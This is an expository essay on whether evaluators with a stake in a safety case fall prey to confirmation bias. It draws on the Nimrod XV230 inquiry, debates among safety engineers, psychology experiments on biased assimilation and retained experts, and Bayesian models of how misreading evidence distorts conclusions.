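# Confirmation bias among evaluators with a stake in a favoured approach, and whether devil's advocates improve safety cases

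## Safety cases and the people who write and check them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator, and developers of advanced AI have begun to do the same. The people who write a safety case, and often the people who check it, have a stake in the verdict, such as money, career, reputation or attachment to a method. Critics argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour a conclusion already held or wanted. One popular remedy is the devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the group's preferred conclusion, regardless of their own view.

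Safety cases came out of industrial accidents, most of them British. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Until 1974 British law mostly prescribed particular safeguards for each industry, and the rules lagged behind the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals instead. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, responsibility then shifted towards operators, and whoever ran a dangerous activity had to work out the risks and show how they controlled them. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, described the safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", which would make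 the operator both its author and its first reader.

### An example: the infusion pump

Richard Hawkins, a safety engineer at the University of York, illustrates a safety case with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Each term must be defined. A design document specifies which pump the claim covers, a user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British standard.

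The author then turns each entry in the hazard log, a running list of the ways the pump could hurt someone, into a sub-claim. The log has three entries: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. The author keeps dividing the sub-claims until each one rests directly on a piece of evidence, such as a test result or an audit report. If the three sub-claims hold and the log is complete, the top claim follows.

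The log is incomplete. Earlier infusion pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials, and nobody had entered that hazard. This is a defeater, a specific doubt that, unless answered, breaks or weakens a step in a safety case. All three sub-claims could be true and very well supported, and the pump could still harm patients. The fix is to add the allergy to the log and a fourth sub-claim, with its own evidence, to the argument.

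Some defeaters fail. Another doubt about the pump was that users might modify it so that it no longer matched its design document, but the developers answered with tests showing that it was tamper-proof. Hawkins calls all such doubts "challenges" and sorts them by what they attack. A rebuttal offers evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting challenge attacks the link between the claim and its support. Either can succeed at any time in the life of the system, because a safety argument is inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more probable but does not prove it.

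The allergy also shows that a safety case is most exposed to problems its own evidence would not reveal. Somebody had to look beyond the three sub-claims and their evidence, in the records of other pumps, to find it, and how hard people look depends partly on what they hope to find.

### Who writes, who checks, and what they stand to gain

In the British nuclear industry, the company that holds the site licence produces the safety case and government inspectors assess it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), tells those inspectors what to expect but leaves the format to the licensee. In military aviation, the people accountable for the risk to life must make the case, though contractors have often drafted it. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make the case for their own part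 of the work. At AI developers, the company's own staff write the safety case, or a looser document called a risk report, and the reviewers are usually colleagues from another team or outside evaluators invited by the developer.

The people who write and check safety cases have different stakes in them. A developer wants to sell or release the system on time, without paying for a redesign. Tim Kelly, another York safety engineer, wrote that authors who start work only after the design is final may find a problem when redesign has become economically or politically unacceptable. They then write what he called an "apologetic safety case", which concedes that some part does not quite work and explains why that is acceptable. A consultant earns a fee and hopes for another contract. An engineer who spent years on a safety method has a reputation tied to it and may also be fond of it. An outside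 checker may depend on the developer for access or the next commission, and a regulator who approved last year's version has a reason to approve this year's too.

Inspectors see signs of this in finished documents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists a "good news culture" among the common faults, in which authors play down difficulties or defer them to a future action plan. According to its guide, when authors fall back on expert judgement, that judgement usually supports the case and seldom calls for further work or investment. An honest expert should sometimes conclude that the case is not supported or that more work is needed.

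### What counts as confirmation bias

A biased author of the pump case believes the pump is safe, while a fraudulent one knows of a bad result and hides it. Bias also differs from plain error, such as a misplaced decimal point, which can make a pump look more dangerous as easily as it can make it look safer. If errors across many documents lean one way, that is a reason to suspect something more than carelessness.

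Bias is hard to distinguish from a reasonable prior belief. An engineer who has watched a design work for years should expect it to keep working, and should want a surprising bad result checked. Peter Ladkin, who taught logic and worked with safety assessors at the University of Bielefeld, gave arithmetic as the extreme case in a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. If he adds two and two and gets something other than four, he looks for his mistake, and nobody should call that bias. An expectation becomes bias when it affects how someone searches for or interprets evidence more than the earlier evidence warrants.

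Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, wanted to reserve the term for something narrower still. In what he gives as its original sense, a person believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world as if it were true, and for that reason alone comes to believe it more strongly. He also thought it hard to accuse someone of confirmation bias if their belief was true. Derek Jones, on the same list, disagreed, arguing that a correct belief can still come from biased handling of the evidence. Jones's usage suits the study of safety cases better, because most systems that pass review never have a serious accident. If a good outcome ruled out bias, nobody could detect an evaluator's bias until an accident happened.

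### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry, and the British government published his report in October 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in flight when it was lost. Haddon-Cave's report into the loss concludes that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during that refuelling. It escaped through a valve, ran back along the fuselage and entered a bay that contained a very hot air duct. It is at least as likely as not that no component failed. The danger was in the design and built up in three steps: the duct in about 1969, an addition to the hot-air system in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is meant to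 catch this kind of hazard.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of that safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

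The Military Aviation Authority now teaches from the mistakes in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected a bay that had neither. It stated that a hot duct operated only while the engines were starting, but crews used it routinely throughout flight. It described the ducting as insulated, although the insulation had gaps and was missing in places. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, even though the fleet had recorded 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight by 2006. It also did not identify the danger from a valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could come out of it during refuelling and get back into the aircraft.

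Every one of those mistakes made the aircraft look safer than it was. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an inquiry into a fire will naturally find the errors that hid the fire risk. Any mistakes that made the aircraft look more dangerous than it was killed nobody, so the inquiry had less reason to dwell on them.

Haddon-Cave's own explanation was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were writing down something they already knew. Thirty years of flying is real evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of overflowing fuel and a hot duct. The aircraft had also flown without its permanent refuelling equipment for part of that time. In November 2004, while work on the safety case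 was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Financial pressure reinforced the assumption of safety, as the logistics organisation responsible for supporting the fleet was trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years.

Concealment and neglect contributed to the failure as well as bias. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer at handover meetings in 2004. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the duct hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read any of the reports, which removed the one check that was supposed to be independent. The Nimrod case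 therefore shows that a shared assumption of safety can survive four years of formal safety analysis, but not how much of the failure that assumption caused.

Aircrew and ground crew had the strongest personal interest in finding the flaw, but they took little part in the safety case. They knew how the duct worked and how often the couplings leaked, yet operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not even know that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave concluded that writers of safety cases in general argued that a platform was safe when they should have been examining why it might not be, and he called the results self-fulfilling prophecies. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". Eight years later, in a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) still listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the shortcomings of the military regime.

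### Leveson's charge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the bias to the assignment itself. If a regulator asks people to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to pass over evidence that it is not. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) traces this criticism to her 2011 paper and lists it among the four main objections to safety cases. Hawkins's summary of her work includes two related complaints. Authors often begin the safety case after the design is complete, when the pressure to show that the system is safe is highest, and they often treat the document as the goal.

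On Leveson's account, an author instructed to argue that a system is safe would be prone to confirmation bias even without a stake in the outcome. A financial or reputational stake would add to that bias. Hiring an author with nothing to gain would therefore remove the added bias but leave the bias created by the instructions.

Leveson also worries about the checkers. Rae (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, reports her view that a safety-case regime draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, observes that certification regimes differ greatly in how they decide that a risk is acceptable and in what evidence they demand. Ladkin took her to be claiming that people wrongly conclude "this system is acceptably safe" more often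 under a safety-case regime than under one where developers complete a checklist of specific measures. Leveson proposes having authors argue that the system is unsafe.

### The replies

Ladkin doubted the whole idea. He had worked closely with six to twelve professional assessors of safety-critical systems, most of them under safety-case regimes, and reported no sign in their work of "anything I could call a systematic bias". Over decades of teaching logic, he had formed the same impression of students once they had learned the material. He also knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who do not call it a safety case, and to regulators who do. He reasoned that assessors' thinking should be affected equally in both settings.

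This last argument answers the comparison well but doesn't address the rest. If assessors in both regimes lean towards approval, the regimes will look alike and the lean will still be there. The report about his colleagues is weaker. It is one man's impression of a few people he respected, with no count of the flaws they missed, and a colleague who shares an assumption is unlikely to notice it. Ladkin did see another kind of pressure. One international standard lets developers reuse old software as "proven in use" if they have "adequate documentation", but it doesn't define "adequate", and he said that assessors came under pressure to accept less than they should. He blamed vague rules and proposed writing clearer ones. But vague rules also make it easiest for a stake to bias an assessor's judgement.

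Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, made a different point in the same exchange, saying that authors naturally set out to argue that a system is safe but can claim only what the evidence supports. After the Waterfall rail accident in Australia, a commission of inquiry recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains, and White began a safety case expecting to show that the device made a train safer. The evidence showed that it raised the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it would be better. White conceded that an author could have ignored that evidence, but called this "just dishonesty", like ignoring bad test results, which engineers can do under any regime.

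The door release case shows that intending to argue for safety is not itself bias, and that an author can follow the evidence to an unwelcome conclusion. But it is a single case, and its author chose to tell it. White also considers only authors who follow the evidence or dishonestly ignore it, whereas Leveson worries most about honest authors who never look where the unfavourable evidence is, as in the pump example, where nobody suppressed the allergy.

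White's better argument against using a tick-list instead was the example of Piper Alpha. The platform had a deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and emergency shut-offs. All of these would have been ticked, but nobody had to explain how together they made the platform safe. A written argument at least gives critics reasoning to challenge.

Other specialists partly agree with Leveson. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some of her criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that authors only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Hawkins's own method requires authors to list the challenges to each level of the argument before moving to the next, because he thinks that leaving all the doubts to a later reviewer encourages authors to dwell on the positive. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within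 Safety Case Arguments*, makes the strongest claim, that researchers have shown a safety case free of the bias to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Even if that is right, the bias could still be too small to change many verdicts.

On this evidence, Leveson's mechanism is plausible, and the replies show only that it does not always determine the outcome. Neither Ladkin nor White offered a measurement, and the Nimrod inquiry could not provide one. Habli and colleagues add that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work, which applies to the proposed remedies as much as to safety cases. Evidence from elsewhere is therefore needed on how much a stake distorts the way people weigh evidence, and whether assigning someone to oppose them measurably corrects that distortion.

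## How a preferred conclusion changes the weighing of evidence

A critic who calls an evaluator's reading of the evidence biased needs a standard for an unbiased one. Probability theory provides a rule for how much each result should change a belief. An evaluator can depart from that rule when choosing tests, interpreting ambiguous results, checking results or deciding when to stop. Psychologists have studied all of these steps, mostly in people who had opinions on the matter but no financial stake in it.

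### What a result should count for

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a system is safe, and a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A safe system passes with probability 0.7 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A fail has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against the claim, even if it looks good in a document.

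Bayes' rule, the theorem that says how evidence should change a belief, is simple when one writes beliefs as odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Someone who thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe starts at odds of 1 to 1. One pass moves the odds to 7 to 3, a 70 per cent chance that the system is safe, and a second independent pass moves them to 49 to 9, about 84 per cent. A pass and a fail cancel out. The evaluator's hopes are not part of Bayes' rule, and their earlier belief enters only once, as the odds before the result.

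### Choosing tests

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two" and tried triples such as 6, 8, 10. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase, so they were told that each of these triples fitted, and they grew confident in a wrong answer. They could have discovered their mistake only by trying a triple they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

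Psychologists took this as a demonstration of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) gave it a more neutral name, the positive test strategy: people test cases where they expect to find what they are looking for. They do this even when they have no preference about the answer, and it is often a good way to find out that they are wrong.

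Suppose a device has 1,000 operating conditions, 50 of which are dangerous. Its hazard log also lists 50 conditions, but only 40 of those are dangerous. The log therefore contains ten false alarms and omits ten real hazards.

| Where the tester looks | Error the tester can find | Chance of finding one per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the log | False alarm | 10 in 50, or 20% |
| Conditions not in the log | Missing hazard | 10 in 950, or about 1% |
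| Conditions known to have caused harm | Missing hazard | 10 in 50, or 20% |

Checking conditions in the log and checking known cases of harm are both positive tests, and both expose errors about 19 times as often as checking unlisted conditions at random. Klayman and Ha derived the general rule. If a share p of cases has the property of interest, and the hypothesis picks out about the same share, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a test of a random case outside the hypothesis. Positive testing is therefore sound when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have it.

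Testing only cases that fit a hypothesis fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task. The insulin pump's hazard log was too narrow in the same way. It omitted allergy, and no test of the listed hazards could have revealed that. Records of past harm are much more useful than random trials for finding rare hazards.

The choice of which cases to test also depends on which error matters most. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who worries most about hiring someone incompetent, with a doctor facing a serious infectious disease, who worries most about missing a case and so should re-examine people who tested negative. A safety evaluator is usually in the doctor's position and has to look for failures among the conditions that the safety case calls safe. The evaluator therefore has to test where they expect success, and the value of those tests depends on whether they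 pick the conditions most likely to prove the claim wrong or the ones most likely to pass.

A preference for one answer can easily influence which test people choose. In experiments by Mark Snyder and William Swann, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The Nimrod's thirty years of flights were similarly weak evidence of safety, because a flawed aircraft would probably have completed nearly all of them too. A weak test does no harm if the tester knows how little it proves. But in *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) concluded from the psychological literature that people do not fully appreciate how little such tests prove.

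Ryan Tweney and colleagues reran Wason's task with a small change of wording. They told people each triple was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying it did or did not fit the rule. People still ran positive tests, but on both categories, and far more of them found the answer.

### Reading ambiguous results

For the best-known experiment on mixed evidence, described in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 undergraduates from 151 who had answered a questionnaire. Half supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it was a deterrent. Both groups thought most research supported their view.

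Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates between states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the penalty. The experimenters swapped the methods for half the students, so that neither method was always paired with the same conclusion. Each description came with a critique and a defence of the method.

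Students on both sides of the death penalty debate thought more highly of whichever study agreed with them, regardless of its method. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, by the psychologist MacCoun (1998), quotes two supporters of the death penalty on a comparison between states. When the comparison found deterrence, one praised the researchers for their "carefully selected group of states". When it found none, another saw "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

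The students also rated how their views had changed on scales from −8 to +8. Supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment and more certain that it worked, while opponents said the reverse (p < .01 for both). Two studies of similar quality with opposite results should have roughly cancelled out.

Psychologists use "biased assimilation" for people's tendency to rate evidence more favourably when it agrees with their views, and "polarisation" for two sides moving further apart. Biased assimilation has held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial amount of it across four studies, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* (*Political Psychology*, 2026) treats it as well established. It also occurs without strong political convictions. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people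 to predict a study's outcome before reading about it, and those who had guessed right rated its method more highly. However, MacCoun's review adds that in disputes like the one over capital punishment, the effect is robust among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates.

The evidence for polarisation is weaker. Lord and his co-authors asked students how much they thought their views had changed, rather than measuring those views before and after. Miller and colleagues also found polarisation in self-reported change, but neutral readers could not detect it in the participants' essays. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation was real but infrequent. They found it just as common among people who wrote about or discussed the topic without reading any mixed evidence.

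Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the death penalty procedure with nearly 700 people and measured their beliefs before and after on a seven-point scale. Belief in deterrence generally moved in the direction of the studies people read. Even among conservatives, the group most favourable to capital punishment, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about half a point. Preference seems to slow a change in beliefs much more often than it pushes them the opposite way, so an evaluator who dismisses an unwelcome report as poor work may still move some way towards its conclusion.

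In 1991, Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same accounts of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and of a false military alert that could have led to a missile launch. Rabin and Schrag report that 54 per cent of the supporters said they had become more pro-nuclear and 7 per cent less so, while 45 per cent of the opponents said they had become more anti-nuclear and 7 per cent less so. These figures are again self-reported changes, with the weakness just described. But the study is closer to safety engineering, since safety cases also have to deal with near misses. A near miss is ambiguous because it shows both that something failed and that the remaining defences held.

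Such experiments don't settle whether belief causes the slanted reading, because supporters and opponents may differ in other ways. John Darley and Paget Gross avoided this problem in 1983 by creating the belief themselves. They showed 70 undergraduates a nine-year-old girl in either a prosperous or a poor neighbourhood and asked some of them to estimate her reading level. The estimates averaged 4.29 and 3.90 school grades respectively. The other students also watched the same video of her answering test questions with mixed success. Their estimates averaged 4.67 and 3.71, more than double the gap between the groups who hadn't seen the video.

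A preferred conclusion can change how someone weighs evidence only when there is room for interpretation. Rabin and Schrag observe that a teacher can read a muddled answer as creative or stupid, but has much less freedom when marking a multiple-choice paper. Vague safety standards leave an evaluator as free as a teacher marking a muddled answer.

### Checking results

Asymmetric scrutiny means checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers, who specialised in behaviour modification, rated the method more highly when the results suited their approach. The manuscripts also contained a technical mistake that Mahoney had not planned, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it. Their criticism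 was correct, so the bias here was that reviewers who liked the results did not check carefully enough.

Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent more effort examining arguments against their own position than arguments for it, especially when they felt strongly about the issue. An engineer who is fond of a method could therefore check its failures carefully and honestly but still misjudge it, because they would check its successes less closely.

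Scientific training does not remove the tendency. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then asked them to judge research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs as better research, especially if the beliefs were strong.

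Koehler then tested practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). According to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38 per cent of the parapsychologists and 30 per cent of the sceptics replied. They judged a hypothetical telepathy experiment, with Koehler varying both its result and the quality of its safeguards, such as how it separated the sender from the receiver. Both groups rated the experiment more highly when they agreed with its result. The effect was stronger among the sceptics, but that difference was only marginally significant. The study relies on roughly 110 replies from people who chose to answer, so it is better evidence that the effect exists among scientists than of its size.

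Checking only unfavourable results can distort a record even when every result is read correctly. Suppose an unsafe system takes 100 tests, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. About 30 results will be favourable and 70 unfavourable. The evaluator reruns the 70 unfavourable tests, reasonably suspecting an equipment fault, and replaces the old results with the new ones. About 21 of the reruns come out favourable, so the record now has about 51 favourable results and 49 unfavourable ones, all from real tests. Rerunning the 30 favourable tests as well would turn about 21 of them unfavourable and return the record to about 30 against 70. Readers can also correct for the selective reruns if they know about them, but the final table alone doesn't show them.

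### Deciding when to stop

People often stop checking once they get a result they like. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students whether they had tested positive for a made-up enzyme that was supposedly linked to a disease. Those who got the bad news were more than twice as likely to test themselves again.

An early view formed on poor evidence can also be hard to shift. In a 1964 experiment that Rabin and Schrag describe, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Everyone saw the same final image, but fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture identified it correctly, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. People who draft the conclusion of a safety case before most of the testing is done may be in the same position as those who started with a very blurred picture.

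Suppose an evaluator keeps testing an unsafe system until favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by one, and then stops. If each test is right 70 per cent of the time, 3 in 7 unsafe systems (43 per cent) will eventually reach that point, most of them on the first test. The record would be accurate, but a lead of one moves even odds only to 7 to 3 in favour of safety, and the harm comes from accepting that as enough evidence.

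How much is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. MacCoun gives the standard formula, which for a safety case says to approve only if the probability of safety exceeds

cost of wrongly approving / (cost of wrongly approving + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If wrongly approving the system is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the evaluator should approve it only when more than 95 per cent confident that it is safe. Starting from even odds, the evaluator would need four more favourable results than unfavourable ones, a lead that only about 3 per cent of unsafe systems would ever produce. A developer's stake tends to lower the threshold, because a wrong rejection harms the developer at once, while much of the harm from a wrong approval falls on other people.

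### The Rabin–Schrag model

Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of someone who misreads evidence without knowing it. There are two hypotheses, here "safe" and "unsafe", and each test result points to the true one with probability θ, greater than one half. The evaluator always correctly reads a result that agrees with their current leaning, but has a probability q of misreading a conflicting result as agreeing. Otherwise, they follow Bayes' rule.

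Suppose the system is unsafe, θ is 0.7, and the evaluator already leans towards "safe" and misreads 30 per cent of unfavourable results as favourable. Of 100 tests, about 30 wrongly favour safety and 70 count against it. The evaluator misreads 21 of those 70 and so perceives 51 results for safety and 49 against. The one-sided reruns produced the same split because they also gave each unfavourable result a 30 per cent chance of becoming favourable.

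Each result the evaluator perceives as favourable multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and each one perceived as unfavourable divides them by 7/3, so only the difference between the counts matters. Two more perceived favourable results than unfavourable ones turn even odds into (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, an 84 per cent probability that the system is safe. The evaluator's initial lean towards safety would raise this probability further. Read correctly, the results are 70 unfavourable and 30 favourable, a difference of 40 the other way, which turns even odds into (7/3)⁴⁰ to 1, or roughly 500 trillion to 1, that the system is unsafe.

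The point at which more testing starts to strengthen the wrong belief follows in a few steps. When the system is unsafe, the share of results that the evaluator perceives as favourable is

(1 − θ) + qθ

The first term is the tests that are wrong, and the second is the correct tests that the evaluator misreads. The wrong belief grows, on average, when this share exceeds one half:

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2

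qθ > θ − 1/2

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When tests are right 70 per cent of the time (θ = 0.7), the threshold is a misreading rate of about 28.6 per cent, so a rate of 30 per cent is just over it. The threshold is about 44 per cent for tests that are right 90 per cent of the time, but only about 9 per cent for tests that are right 55 per cent of the time, so more accurate tests protect against bias as well as error.

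The 51 to 49 split is an average, and it applies only while the evaluator leans towards "safe". A run of bad results could tip the evaluator the other way, after which the same bias would favour the truth. If the initial lean is equivalent to a single test result, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives about a 6 per cent chance that the evaluator in this example goes on believing in safety for ever. If the evaluator misreads half of the unfavourable results, the chance rises to 57 per cent. At that rate, while the lean lasts, 100 tests would on average appear to split 65 to 35 in favour of safety, which would turn even odds on safety into more than 100 billion to 1.

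The most questionable assumption is that people misread unfavourable results as favourable. Guess and Coppock's participants behaved more as if they gave unwelcome evidence less weight. Rabin and Schrag correctly say that a model in which people merely overlook conflicting evidence gives the same qualitative results, but the threshold doubles to 2 − 1/θ. An evaluator who ignored 30 per cent of the unfavourable results would count 30 for safety and 49 against, and would still conclude, at odds of about 10 million to 1, that the system was unsafe. With these tests, the evaluator would have to ignore more than 57 per cent of the unfavourable results to conclude that the system was safe.

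Some direct evidence supports the stronger assumption. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how clients judge financial advisers, and almost two thirds of their participants made choices that fitted a model in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe. Estimating q for safety evaluators would require measurements on paid experts rather than on clients or students.

Rabin and Schrag also prove that a biased evaluator in their model is right more often than wrong but, on average, too confident. An outsider can therefore treat the verdict as evidence, though weaker evidence than the evaluator's confidence suggests. Someone who has only recently changed their mind is likely to be underconfident, because they spent most of the inquiry misreading evidence that supported their new view. By this reasoning, Tracy White's finding that the emergency door release made trains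 more dangerous deserves extra weight, since White began by expecting the opposite.

### When doubting a surprising result is rational

Bayes' rule supports Ladkin's view that looking for a mistake behind a surprising result is not bias, but only up to a point.

Suppose an engineer's odds are 99 to 1 that a system is safe. The test rig jams 5 per cent of the time and then reports a failure whatever the system does. Otherwise it is always right. If the rig reports a failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.05, because a safe system would produce that report with probability 0.05 and an unsafe one with probability 1. The odds fall to about 5 to 1, so the engineer should now be 83 per cent sure of safety instead of 99 per cent. The probability that the rig jammed is 84 per cent, so the engineer is right to check it. There is much less reason to check the rig after a pass, because a jammed rig cannot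 produce one.

An engineer might mistakenly conclude that the failure means very little because the rig probably jammed. If the engineer uses the 84 per cent in the likelihood ratio instead of the true jamming rate of 5 per cent, the ratio becomes 0.84 and confidence in safety falls only from 99 per cent to 98.8. This counts the prior belief twice, because it helped produce the 84 per cent and is also used as the starting odds.

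The difference becomes serious when failures accumulate. Three failures on three separate rigs should turn odds of 99 to 1 for safety into about 81 to 1 against it. An engineer who uses the original 99 to 1 odds to explain away each failure in turn ends up as confident as before.

Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who uses what they know of a student to interpret an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably do this, but would be wrong to then treat the resulting grade as new evidence of the student's ability. Lord and colleagues made the same distinction about the students in their experiment, who were entitled to trust one study more than the other. The students' "sin" was to use evidence they had interpreted in the light of a belief as further support for that belief.

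This defence justifies some of the behaviour in the experiments. A scientist who is almost certain that telepathy does not exist should suspect a hidden flaw in any study that finds it, so part of what Koehler measured may have been reasonable. But the defence does not justify giving a lower mark to safeguards that a study's report describes in full, because those safeguards are the same whatever the result. Ditto and Lopez's students had good reason to repeat a test with a surprising result, but doubting the test gave them no reason to rate the disease as less serious than other students did.

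The defence also depends on where the prior came from. Someone who started at even odds and saw the same failure would put the chance of a jammed rig at about 10 per cent, not 84. The engineer's greater suspicion of the rig is justified only if the 99 to 1 odds rest on separate evidence about that fault. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did not rest on such evidence. A stake in the approach is not evidence of safety, so it cannot justify raising the starting odds. MacCoun points out that even a well-founded prior cannot justify a different estimate of how strong the new evidence is.

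## How large the effect is among experts with a stake

The students in the death penalty experiments had opinions to defend, but no client, employer or method of their own. Researchers have also studied professionals who had such a stake. In the cleanest experiments, everyone gets the same evidence and is randomly assigned a stake in one answer, so a consistent gap between the groups must come from the stake. Records of real work are more realistic, but differences in them can also come from who chose to work for whom and who could pay for the better study.

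Psychologists often report such a gap as a standardised difference, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0, the groups have the same average. If d is 0.85 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above 80 per cent of the lower group.

### Being hired by one side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess how dangerous an offender is. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of these experts to score the same case files. The researchers misled some experts into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others into thinking they were working for the defence.

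According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts took a free course on two scoring instruments. Three weeks later they came back for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case. A retired lawyer, posing as the attorney for one side, gave them a 15-minute talk suited to that side and left. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the job was staged.

One of the instruments, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies a good deal on the assessor's judgement. The other, the Static-99R, is a more standardised estimate of the risk of reoffending. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with effect sizes (d) as high as 0.85.

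On the PCL-R, the gap between prosecution and defence experts averaged about three points in each of the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent. Assessors usually treat a score of 30 as the danger mark, so six points can decide how a court sees someone. The gap on the Static-99R was smaller.

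The 0.85 figure is the largest effect in the experiment, so it overstates the typical one. But a short talk and a one-off fee create only a weak stake, whereas an expert in a real trial may spend weeks with a legal team and hope to be hired again.

Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that they needed an experiment because the same pattern they had seen in real cases might simply have come from lawyers hiring experts who already leaned their way. Experts also select their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those 18 averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support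 for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side or the court.

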